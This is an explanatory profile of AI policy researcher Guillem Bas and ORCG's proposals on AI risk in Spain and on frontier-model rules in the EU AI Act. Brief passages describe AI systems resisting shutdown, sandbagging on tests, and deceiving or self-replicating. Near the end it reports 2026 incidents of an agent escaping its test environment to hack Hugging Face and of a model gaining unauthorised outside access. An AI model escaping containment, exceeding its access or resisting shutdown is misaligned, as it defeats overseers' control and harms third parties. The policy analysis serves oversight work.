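# Guillem Bas: career and AI policy work at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

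## Who is Guillem Bas, and what is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales?

Guillem Bas (in full Guillem Bas Graells) is an AI policy researcher who has worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), or "Global Catastrophic Risks Observatory". ORCG is a science-diplomacy organisation for Spanish-speaking countries. It connects experts with government decision-makers, for whom it writes reports and policy proposals. Bas's publications cover AI risk management in Spain, the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models, techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and Europe's public supercomputers.

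Spain held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2023, when the EU settled the text of its AI Act. In its theory of change (a document on how its activities should lead to results), ORCG credits Spain with a crucial part in the deal, both for its commitment to regulating general-purpose models and for mediating between the other governments and the European Parliament. A Spanish-speaking group with detailed proposals on those models was well placed to be heard. In October 2023, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), which Bas wrote alone, put six recommendations to the negotiators.

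### The terms and the law

A global catastrophic risk is one that could seriously harm humanity worldwide. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war as examples. ORCG also includes advanced AI because people could use it for cyberattacks or manipulation, or to help develop biological weapons, and because later systems might cause a catastrophe with no human directing them.

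A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A frontier model is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. Both terms were common in the 2023 policy debate. The final AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model" and puts extra duties on the most capable ones, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

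Regulators need a way to identify those models, and the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A law can therefore set a compute threshold and apply stricter rules to models trained with more compute than that. But training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, and several of Bas's papers deal with this limitation.

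The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the IE Center for the Governance of Change (2024). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each worked out a position. The three institutions then negotiated the text in closed talks, known as a trilogue, and announced a political agreement on 9 December 2023. According to ORCG's *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, the member states approved the text on 2 February 2024, the main parliamentary committees on 13 February, and the full Parliament on 13 March.

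The Act became law later that year and has been coming into force in stages (The Irish Times, 2026). One recent stage bears directly on Bas's subject. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, would gain enforcement powers over their providers on 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported just before that date that the Commission's list of systemic risks included cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. This list is close to the one in ORCG's theory of change, although many people in the field were naming the same dangers by 2023.

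### Education and job titles

The fullest biography of Bas is a two-sentence entry on a Meetup page for a public talk in Barcelona. It lists a BA in International Relations from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university, and an MA in Security and Technology from the National School of Political Science and Public Administration. The latter appears to be SNSPA, a state university in Bucharest, based only on the English form of its name, because the page gives no city.

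Bas's degrees, then, are in international politics and security. The Meetup page gives the governance of AI, in both the near and the long term, as Bas's main interest, but neither that page nor Bas's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum contains any account of how the interest began. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

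Bas has appeared under three job titles, likely in this order: "responsible for Policy Transfer" on the Meetup page, which probably dates from 2023; "AI Policy Officer" in a late 2023 list from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB; and "AI Policy Lead" on the forum profile, which Bas opened in April 2023. The order is not certain because neither the Meetup page nor the profile dates the title.

The term "policy transfer" comes from ORCG's theory of change, which divides influence on governments into five steps: getting a risk onto an institution's agenda, helping the officials there understand it, getting measures into laws or national plans, following up on whether anyone carries them out, and passing the measures on to other countries, which is the transfer. Bas's colleague Ulloa has the title "Policy Transfer Professional", so this may have been ORCG's general title for its policy staff, and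 Bas's may have narrowed to AI later.

### ORCG's beginnings and its work beyond AI

ORCG started in February 2023, according to *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023), its summary of its first year, which Bas also signed. JorgeTorresC is the forum name of Jorge Torres. Some early documents use the shorter name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, or RCG.

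In its theory of change, ORCG argues that most global risks could begin anywhere, yet the groups working on them are mostly in the English-speaking world and, to a lesser extent, central and northern Europe. A new group in a neglected region should therefore find opportunities that nobody has taken. ORCG adds that proposals work only if they fit a country's institutions and politics, which takes people who study that country. It also says that a common language lets one organisation reach 20 countries and some 680 million people, though that count includes Portuguese-speaking Brazil. The argument is reasonable, but it rests partly on ORCG's own tally of the many opportunities it found in nine months, from which it concludes that many more must exist.

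AI was one of ORCG's three initial areas. Another was the abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which a nuclear war, a supervolcano or an asteroid impact fills the atmosphere with particles and farming collapses. ORCG's theory of change cites Xia and colleagues (2022), who estimate that some southern countries would keep relatively good conditions for feeding their people, and it places Argentina and Uruguay among them. ORCG's first report therefore dealt with food security in Argentina, and it wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for the country's 2024–2030 disaster plan. The chapter went into the working manual of one of the technical commissions behind the plan. That is real access for a group in its first year, though a working manual is not adopted policy.

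ORCG's remaining area was biological risk. It proposed ways to prevent and detect new infectious diseases in Guatemala, and it mapped Latin America's high-containment laboratories, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens. It counted three laboratories at the highest biosafety level, in Brazil and Argentina, and 41 at the levels just below, and it found no standard regulation across the region.

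By the end of 2023, the organisation had produced four reports and four academic articles, and journals had accepted three of the articles. In its recap of 2024, ORCG describes four lines of work, including a new one on risk management systems in general. It published a new edition of its report on Latin America, with a prologue by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. On AI, the staff took part in several working groups for the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. They also planned a website called AI Risk Explorer and published *Compute for Good*, a report on public supercomputers by Bas and Acelas (2024).

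### Colleagues

Jaime Sevilla was director of the Observatorio while also studying trends in machine learning at Epoch, a research institute whose staff worked with Bas on a paper about improving models after training. By the end of 2024, the director was Juan García. Bas's forum profile shows who else was involved. The table covers the ten most recent of the fourteen posts there, which run from June 2023 to April 2025.

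| Colleague | Posts signed with Bas, of ten | What the posts were about |
|---|---|---|
| Jorge Torres | 10 | All of them: reports, yearly recaps, recruitment and appeals for money |
| Mónica Ulloa | 8 | AI risk in Spain, laboratories, Guatemala, Latin America, the 2023 recap, recruitment, the 2025 appeal |
| Roberto Tinoco | 8 | The same eight as Ulloa |
| Jaime Sevilla | 6 | AI risk in Spain, Guatemala, Latin America, the 2023 recap, recruitment |
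| Juan García | 5 | Latin America, both yearly recaps, the appeals of 2024 and 2025 |
| Claudette Salinas | 4 | Laboratories, Guatemala, Latin America, the 2023 recap |

These are mostly team announcements. Nine people signed the post about diseases in Guatemala, so Bas's name on it is little evidence that Bas did the research or has expertise in epidemiology. The AI work is easier to attribute. Bas posted the two earliest AI pieces on the list, one on Spain's regulatory sandbox (a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems against the rules) and one surveying the risks of AI. The October 2023 position paper has only Bas's name on it.

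### Recognition and public appearances

In 2023, when his organisation was less than a year old, Bas was on the Santander–CIDOB "35 under 35" list. CIDOB compiles the list for its Future Leaders Forum, with support from Banco Santander. That year's edition focused heavily on technology policy and also included Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, and Evdoxia Nerantzi, a policy officer at the European Commission.

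The forum met online on 21 November 2023. Arco Escriche's (2023) account of the debate for CIDOB, in *Bridging the digital global governance gap*, draws on that session and on video interviews with people from the list. Its discussion does not name or quote Bas. It suggests that public bodies should fund sandboxes for new technologies, a subject Bas had written about seven months earlier, but does not attribute the idea to anyone.

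Two talks from the same year are certainly Bas's, since Torres and colleagues list them under Bas's name. At EAGx Berlin, a regional conference of the effective altruism movement, Bas spoke on "Regional Diversity in Global Catastrophic Risk and AI risk Management", restating ORCG's founding argument. Bas also spoke on "AI Governance: Opportunities and Challenges" at a Barcelona meetup hosted by Adevinta, an online classifieds company. This seems to be the event on the Meetup page. If so, Bas spoke alongside two technical researchers: Adrià Garriga Alonso, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at FAR AI, and Martín Soto, an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

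ORCG's recap of 2024 includes a short talk called "5 Lessons from the EU AI Act", a poster on forecasting-based AI risk assessment, and a CIDOB–Santander forum on European digital policy. All three would suit Bas, but the recap does not name the speakers. It also gives no byline for the opinion article on avoiding the next global catastrophe that ORCG placed in Planeta Futuro, a section of the Spanish newspaper *El País*, so the article can be attributed only to ORCG. García gave that year's interview to the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo*.

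### Money, and the trail after April 2025

ORCG's funding reflected its donors' interest in AI. In October 2024, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a site meant to give policymakers and researchers reliable information on AI risk scenarios (Good Ventures, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, 2024). An undated Open Philanthropy notice, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, lists another $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Longview Philanthropy funded the work on the Code of Practice.

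The other areas had no such backing. On 11 November 2024 Torres, García and Bas, whose own field was AI, published an ORCG appeal for donations, *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*. They wrote that the AI work had secured its funding, but that without donations most of the projects planned for 2025 on pandemics, food security and risk management would very likely not go ahead. They welcomed the boom in AI safety funding but warned that it could overshadow everything else.

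The appeal listed estimated costs for six projects. The cheapest were studies of pandemic preparedness, at 25,000 to 40,000 each, and the most expensive was a handbook for governments on emerging risks, at 100,000 to 150,000. Together the projects would cost between 280,000 and 435,000, but the appeal doesn't state the currency. If the figures are in dollars, the two Open Philanthropy grants for AI, totalling $322,510, would have covered all six projects at the lower estimate.

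The position was the same in December, when ORCG (2024) reported that its AI initiatives had funding through 2025 but that shortages elsewhere could jeopardise its progress. Bas was one of six signatories of "Emergency call for ORCG support", a post published on 30 April 2025.

That post is the latest on Bas's forum page. The profile there still gives the title "AI Policy Lead", but this is weak evidence of a current job because people often don't update such profiles when they change jobs. If the grant for AI Risk Explorer started when Open Philanthropy awarded it, it would have lasted until about October 2026, so ORCG probably had money for at least one AI project for much of that year. It is unclear whether Bas was working on that project or was still at ORCG.

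## What did Bas's early work say about AI risks, and what did it ask of Spain?

In the first half of 2023, Spain was in a strong position to influence the AI Act. It would soon hold the presidency of the Council, had agreed to host the first regulatory sandbox for the Act, and was setting up the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), the first national agency in the EU created to supervise the law. With this in mind, Bas and colleagues wrote proposals for the sandbox, a survey of AI risks and a full report on how Spain should manage them.

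The Spanish government and the Commission had presented the sandbox in June 2022. It had a budget of €4.3 million from EU recovery funds, and the tests were expected to take about three years. According to *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain*, which Bas posted in April 2023, Spain got the role mainly because its authorities were keen and willing to invest. An earlier Spanish sandbox for financial technology, which drew 67 projects, may also have helped.

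Bas and colleagues expected good practice in Spain to spread through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of large companies to follow EU rules worldwide so that they can sell in Europe. But Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the study they relied on for this point, told them in an interview that companies can meet some requirements in one jurisdiction without meeting them elsewhere. The interview is in the full report, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023).

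### A survey of nine risks

For the survey, which Bas also posted, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales reviewed the literature and consulted four outside experts: José Hernández-Orallo, Pablo Moreno, Max Räuker and Javier Prieto. It asked them to name concrete risks, "both present and future", that EU policymakers should keep in mind when designing regulation and audits. Four people are too few to show how widely experts agree. The survey did not rank the risks, and when a forum reader suggested using forecasts to do so, the reply was that ranking was outside the scope of the work.

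The survey divides nine risks into two groups. Adversarial risks come from the direct action of an agent, which may be a criminal group, a state or a misaligned AI system with goals of its own. They are cyberattacks, the development of strategic technologies such as new weapons, and the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from the wide or high-impact use of AI and have diffuse causes. They are job losses, inequality, biased decisions, unreliable information, faulty automation of critical processes, and "defective optimization", in which a system pursues a measurable target at the expense of what people want. The full report lists eight risks because it treats defective optimization as part of automation.

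Phishing is an example of an adversarial risk. A criminal group could use a language model to write thousands of emails, each tailored to its recipient. If one tricks a hospital employee into giving away a password, the group could lock the hospital's data and demand a ransom. The report cites research finding that GPT-4 made tailored phishing cheap, and it describes the 2023 ransom attack on Barcelona's Hospital Clínic. It does not link that attack to AI, so the full scenario was still a forecast.

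Social media feeds are an example of a structural risk, and the evidence for this one was already stronger. A company builds an algorithm to maximise users' interactions. Posts that provoke anger get the most interactions, so the algorithm shows more of them, and public debate gets worse even though nobody set out to damage it.

The split is harder to apply to accidents. Earlier researchers had separated accidents, misuse and structural risks, but Bas and colleagues merged the first two because the resulting threats often look alike. An AI system that steals money does similar damage whether a thief directs it or it pursues a goal of its own. But many accidents involve no hostile agent. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight for a missile, and a human supervisor decided to wait for more evidence. The survey uses this case to illustrate a structural risk, the automation of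 nuclear command. Yet if an automated system had launched a strike, the cause would have been a single system's error rather than anything diffuse.

The same fault can also fall into either group. The report's discussion of misaligned agents includes a trading system that manipulates the stock market because its developers failed to rule out illegal conduct. As in the social media case, the system maximises a badly chosen target. The trading example is classed as adversarial rather than structural mainly because the trading system seems more like an agent.

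Loss of control has this problem too. In the adversarial version, a system resists being switched off because it can't reach its goal once it is off. The report's experimental evidence for this was modest. In an OpenAI hide-and-seek game, AI players learned to control blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for it, which shows that systems can develop useful intermediate goals but not that they will resist shutdown. In the structural version, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, which can happen without any system resisting human control.

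The survey openly prioritizes clarity over accuracy, and the split is good enough for briefing officials but less useful for choosing policies. The report has to separate the merged risks again because it calls for audits that look for dangers from the AI system itself and simulated attacks that also cover misuse by people.

ORCG returned to these questions in two publications. In a review of 36 studies of AI risk, it called for bridging the gap between present and future harms. In an article on the United States' treatment of AI as a national security issue, it favoured a risk-based approach over a threat-based one. ORCG names no authors for either in its recap of 2024, so the recap doesn't show whether Bas wrote either.

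### Who wrote the report, and how

Bas is the first of the report's six named authors, followed by Roberto Tinoco, Jaime Sevilla, Jorge Torres, Mónica Ulloa and Daniela Tiznado. The report does not list who wrote which part. It is dated June 2023, but its foreword, by the Spanish Socialist MEP Ibán García del Blanco, is from September. García del Blanco, who was interviewed for the report, calls it an excellent step but puts the most emphasis on equal access to AI education, which none of its nine recommendations covers.

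The authors reviewed academic and official documents, conducted twelve interviews and published summaries of them. They chose the interviewees for their relevance and availability. Many worked on the governance or safety of advanced AI, and one, Pablo Villalobos, was Sevilla's colleague at Epoch. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement across the wider field.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a former member of Spain's advisory council on AI, disagreed on several points. He said a technology could have a large ethical impact however much computing power it used, and suggested certifying the process developers use to build a model instead of the model itself. He also thought that testing a law that did not yet exist could waste time and money.

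The report contains some careless errors. The survey correctly cites a finding that 19% of US jobs have at least half their tasks "exposed" to automation, meaning that AI could affect those tasks, but the report misstates it as a prediction that 19% of jobs will be 50% automated. An appendix also garbles a proposal for auditing language models that the main text describes correctly.

### The nine recommendations

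The first recommendation was to find the most capable systems. Authorities would search the EU's planned register of AI systems for any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a level that only GPT-4 was then thought to have passed. Developers would register these systems at least three months before selling them in the EU and, in the longer term, report large training projects before they began. Governments would also track advanced chips, which would make such projects harder to hide.

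They knew a fixed threshold would become outdated. They cite an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later with about a sixteenth of the compute. The estimate comes from computer vision research and may not hold for language models, but they were right to ask for regular revisions.

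Systems above the threshold would face independent audits before release and every year afterwards. Auditors would examine the company's governance, the model's abilities and how people used it. To reduce the risk of leaks, they would run the model through a controlled interface or on the company's own hardware. The developer would pay for the audits, which creates a conflict of interest. The authors expected Deloitte and PwC to play a large part, but they worried about commercial auditors' economic incentives and also asked for more funding for non-profit auditors. They considered internal checks sufficient for most other systems.

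The report also recommends red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE) would run a network of paid experts, and the military's cyber command would lead exercises on essential infrastructure. In another type of exercise, participants would assume that a structural risk had already caused a disaster and work backwards to find out how.

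The fourth recommendation dealt with a loophole in the draft Act, which required providers of high-risk systems to manage "known and foreseeable" risks but did not specify how hard they had to look for them. A careless developer could therefore plead ignorance. Bas and the co-authors wanted the sandbox to focus on this problem and AESIA to decide how much diligence was enough.

Three recommendations applied after release:

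- **Incidents:** Authorities would collect serious incidents in an anonymised database and publish yearly lessons. A parallel database would cover risks that had not yet caused harm.
- **Responsibility:** The original developer would stay legally responsible if someone changed a system's purpose or used it in an unacceptably risky way, even against the instructions. This would also apply to copies of a model that leaked because of poor security.
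- **Withdrawal:** The state secretariat for AI would plan how to inspect harmful systems and take them off the market. Developers would reserve the right to cut off customers' access.

The rule on responsibility is the most demanding of the nine. It gives developers a strong reason to secure their models, but it would be especially hard on those who publish models for anyone to download and modify, and it includes no exception for them. Withdrawal is also less effective for these models, because a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

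The report's last two recommendations concerned the scope of the rules. One was that foundation models should meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the report's additional ones. The Spanish presidency later proposed a separate tier for highly capable models. The other recommendation was for guidelines on applying international humanitarian law to military AI, which the Act excludes.

The April sandbox proposals already included four of these ideas: outside audits, detection by compute, red teaming and an incident database. They were stricter on audits, since developers could not sell a frontier model without the auditor's endorsement. They described the likely costs as relatively low but gave no figures. Small companies had a different view of the costs of regulation in general. The co-founder of one eight-person start-up told Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, that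 the company had no lawyers to deal with the new rules.

The recommendations also fit only part of the report's analysis. Five of the eight risks it identifies are structural, and it criticises policies that look only at the last step before harm. Yet most of its nine recommendations are checks on individual systems, and none directly addresses unemployment or inequality. Villalobos had suggested progressive taxes and a basic income in his interview, but the report recommends neither.

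### What Spain has done since

AESIA's statute, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2023), gives the agency the supervisory duties that EU law on AI assigns to Spain. The report can't be credited with this, because the government had approved the agency's creation in its 2022 budget.

The sandbox took longer. A decree announced in November 2023 opened it to general-purpose systems and foundation models as well as high-risk systems, according to Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act Regulatory Sandbox*. Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, announced the sandbox's start only in April 2025, in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*. By then the Act was law, so Baeza-Yates's objection no longer applied, but the tests could influence only how Spain and others carried it out. Eleven systems had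 completed the programme when it closed in June 2026, according to the ministry's 2026 statement.

The ministry (2025) published 16 guides produced by the sandbox in December 2025. Their subjects include risk management, monitoring after release and serious incidents, according to OECD's *Spanish AI regulatory sandbox pilot guidelines for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). These subjects overlap with the report's recommendations, but any guide to the Act would have to cover them because they are among its requirements. The guides are not binding and focus on high-risk systems, while the report's main concern was frontier models. Because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, Spain had little room to adopt the report's plans for them.

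In May 2026 the Spanish government approved a draft AI law and sent it to parliament. According to the law firm Linklaters, AESIA would be the single point of contact for supervision but would share the work with the data protection authority and the judiciary's governing council. Fines could reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. AESIA would also run a permanent sandbox and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations, and would have ten working days to decide what to do about each report.

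The bill comes closest to the 2023 report in proposing a power to withdraw an AI system from the market after a serious incident, which Linklaters describes as going beyond the Act. Bas and colleagues had asked for plans to make such withdrawals workable. The bill matches the report less closely on databases, since it would create a register of AI systems that manage critical infrastructure, not a collection of incidents. Linklaters' summary includes no red-teaming network or independent audits of frontier models.

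There is no direct evidence that the report influenced any of these measures, though ORCG lists AESIA among the bodies it engaged with in 2024. In its retrospective on the AI Act, ORCG says it contributed information on the EU's use of training compute as a criterion, but it claims no credit for Spain's national measures.

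## What did Bas propose for the most capable models under the EU AI Act?

Bas was the sole author of the October position paper and *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, both relevant to the negotiations on the AI Act. The latter is an undated research note that treats a US executive order of 30 October 2023 as recent. A longer paper, which Bas wrote with Claudette Salinas, Roberto Tinoco and Jaime Sevilla, explains what they thought was wrong with the draft. It came out in the journal *Inteligencia Artificial* on 5 January 2024.

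### Gaps in the Parliament's draft

The AI Act mainly sorts AI systems by use, which doesn't work well for foundation models because they have no single use. The Parliament's draft of May 2023 therefore included Article 28b, which gave providers of foundation models seven duties, including reducing foreseeable risks, reaching "appropriate" levels of safety and performance, writing technical documentation and registering the model in an EU database.

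In *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) compared these duties with the policies that frontier AI researchers were recommending. They found the draft adequate in general but vague in places. It mentioned model evaluations and independent experts only as examples of how a provider might reach the appropriate levels, whereas high-risk systems had to undergo an assessment. They warned that the duties could become mere recommendations, since competition gives companies a reason to spend less on precautions.

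The draft was weakest on what happens after release. Providers had to supply instructions for use and little else. Another article freed a system's original provider from its legal responsibilities once someone else had substantially modified the system, so the provider had less reason to prevent dangerous modifications. The draft did not require developers to announce large training runs, but it did require them to record computing power and training time, a requirement regulators could build on.

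Bas and his co-authors judged the draft by the standards of a young field in which they worked themselves. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, academia and civil society in which 98% supported evaluations, audits and similar checks. This agreement shows that the draft fell short of what experts in the field wanted, but not that the checks would work.

### The six recommendations

For each recommendation in the position paper, Bas supplied a passage of legal text that negotiators could insert into the Act. The paper asked them to:

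1. create a separate tier for frontier models, at first defined by a compute threshold;
2. require independent experts to evaluate those models;
3. make providers manage risks from design through to deployment;
4. make providers keep control of their models after release;
5. set up the AI Office as an independent body with its own legal personality;
6. apply the rules to open frontier models too.

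The first recommendation made the others easier to defend. Small companies had complained that Article 28b was too burdensome, and strict rules could apply to a tier of only a handful of providers without affecting those companies.

Evaluators would test what a model could do and what it tended to do. Bas's examples of dangerous capabilities were deceiving people and "autonomous replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help. The results would help determine whether the provider could sell the model in the EU. Evaluators would also have to anticipate how users might make a model more capable after release, for example by building it into an agent.

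Bas wanted standardised evaluations that left little to the auditor's discretion, with the AI Office coordinating the work. This was a sensible aim, but in 2023 there was no agreed standard to apply. The Parliament acknowledged in its draft that methods for outside audits of foundation models were still under development.

Bas wanted risk management to cover severe and catastrophic risks, and pointed to responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to pause if a model gains dangerous capabilities before adequate protections exist. After release, providers would widen access gradually, keep logs, check their customers' identities and prepare to restrict or shut down a model. Bas also proposed joint and several liability, so an injured party could claim full damages from either the original developer or a company that had modified the model.

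Much of this is impossible once people have downloaded an open model, and Bas's draft wording on access and logs covered only models offered as a service. Almost everything would therefore depend on checks before release for open frontier models, so Bas thought evaluations were especially important for them. He was willing to exempt smaller open models because outside researchers use them to find flaws and study how models work.

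### Why compute, and how to count it

In the research note, Bas argues that compute is a good basis for the first threshold because it predicts a model's capabilities fairly well and because regulators can measure, verify and trace it.

There are two ways to measure it. One is to multiply the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each pass, which requires inside knowledge of the model's design. The other requires knowing only the hardware, the training time and the utilisation rate, which is the share of the chips' maximum speed that training achieves. According to the note, this rate is usually 30% to 40%.

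Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the utilisation rate is 35%. The training compute is then:

10,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is above the 10²⁴ FLOP that Bas suggested as a first threshold and just below the 10²⁵ in the final Act. The same company would pass 10²⁵ with a utilisation rate of 42% or with 17 more days of training.

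Bas proposed that outside auditors examine budgets and chip logs and check whether the reported compute fits the size of the model and its training data. If a model is surprisingly good for the compute reported, the report may be false or the developer may have used a better algorithm. Compute can be traced because large clusters need space and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the best chips or rent them out at scale. Most of those companies are outside the EU, so Bas conceded that enforcement might depend on cooperation with other governments.

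The note describes three factors that should move the threshold over time. Better algorithms lower it, since they halve the compute language models need for a given level of performance every 5 to 13 months. Bas says cheaper hardware also lowers it, but this is less convincing, because a lower price puts a given amount of compute within reach of more developers without making that amount more dangerous. Experience raises the threshold, because as regulators learn what existing models can do and how to manage them, they can worry less about models that have fallen behind the frontier.

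A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have put about ten models from seven organisations in the tier. (The note dates this count to September 2024, evidently a slip for 2023.) A threshold of 10²³ would have added around twenty more, including the open model BLOOM, whose developers probably could not have afforded to meet the extra duties. Bas preferred to set the threshold too low rather than too high because users can improve a model after release. The June 2023 report on Spain, which Bas co-wrote, had used 10²⁵, ten times the threshold suggested in October.

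Bas acknowledged that some abilities do not track compute closely and that models get worse at some tasks as compute grows. Narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery or for finding software vulnerabilities, can also be dangerous with far less compute. For these, Bas suggested looking at the training data or testing for the specific ability, but admitted that the Act might not suit systems outside its high-risk categories.

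Bas advised against relying on test scores yet, though they might seem a more direct measure of capability. Models soon reach the top of many tests, and a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose. The note's solution was to put a general definition in the law and let the Commission set the thresholds and benchmarks separately.

### What the final law says

| Question | Bas in 2023 | Final AI Act |
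|---|---|---|
| What is the compute threshold? | 10²⁴ FLOP at first | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Is the number in the law? | No | Yes, but the Commission can change it |
| Who evaluates the models? | Independent experts | The provider, though the Commission can also do so |
| What is the AI Office? | An independent body | Part of the Commission |
| Are open models exempt? | Not in the top tier | Not in the top tier |

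Of the nine models above 10²⁴ FLOP that Bas listed, only GPT-4 exceeded the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Bas and the Act agree on open models in principle, but the Act's threshold would have excluded the only clear example on the list, Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that anyone could download.

The Act's compute threshold is somewhat flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. If the Commission uses this power, that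 would address most of Bas's concern about a fixed number.

The Act differs most from Bas's proposals on evaluation and the AI Office. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their own models and carry out adversarial testing. The Act requires standardised protocols, as Bas proposed, but not an outside evaluator. It defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. The Office therefore has no separate legal personality, and its political superiors must also consider trade and competitiveness.

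Bas proposed something close to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which exempts open models below the top tier from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright or on summarising the training data.

### Did ORCG influence the formula?

After the deal, ORCG said it was pleased to have contributed "information" to defining a formula that bases duties on criteria such as training compute, citing the two papers by Bas and the journal paper. This modest claim may well be true in the sense that ORCG sent useful material to people involved in the talks, but it is much less clear whether the material changed anything.

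Others had already proposed a separate tier. In July 2023, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, suggested a category of "systemic foundation models", with compute as one possible measure. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society also backed tiers, and the Parliament's draft already required the AI Office to issue thresholds for "large training runs". By 17 October, the news site Euractiv was reporting that the Spanish presidency planned a similar approach, and the presidency's new category won broad support at the next trilogue. Bas's research note cites Zenner, Moës and Euractiv, so Bas did not present the idea as new.

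The timing also weakens ORCG's case. The journal paper came out four weeks after the political agreement, so only an earlier draft could have had any effect. The negotiators also departed from Bas's most specific advice by choosing a number ten times higher than his and writing it into the law.

Bas also suggested number of users and access to tools as future criteria, and the Commission can consider both, besides compute, when deciding whether to designate a model. But Bas took the definition of users from the EU's Digital Services Act and the point about tools from another researcher's forthcoming work, so negotiators could have found them elsewhere. Springlex's *Annex XIII* also lists the estimated cost of training, which is closer to Zenner's proposal.

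Evidence of influence would be a record that negotiators received the papers, followed by a new draft closer to what the papers proposed. An account from a negotiator who used Bas's figures would be stronger evidence. Without either, ORCG most likely gave technical support to an idea that more powerful people already favoured.

### The Code of Practice and the first enforcement

The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice. The Code came out in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

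The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, brings the EU closer to Bas's position on evaluation because it asks signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. It is unclear what ORCG's staff argued for in the working groups on the Code, or whether Bas took part.

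Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

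Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bas had raised two of these subjects in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

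Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. Uuk (2026), summarising *New York Times* reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Bas had wanted risk assessments throughout development. He had also encouraged evaluations during training, but described them as good practice that would be hard to enforce. The position paper focused mainly on what customers might do with a released model, so even its stricter rules might not have prevented an escape during testing.

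In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups sent EU leaders an open letter that was closer to Bas's proposals. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bas had proposed outside checks on both three years earlier.

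### Is the threshold still useful?

The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, although that summer's amendments changed other parts of the Act. The AI Office has added a lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* puts it at 10²³ FLOP, the level that Bas had considered too low for the top tier.

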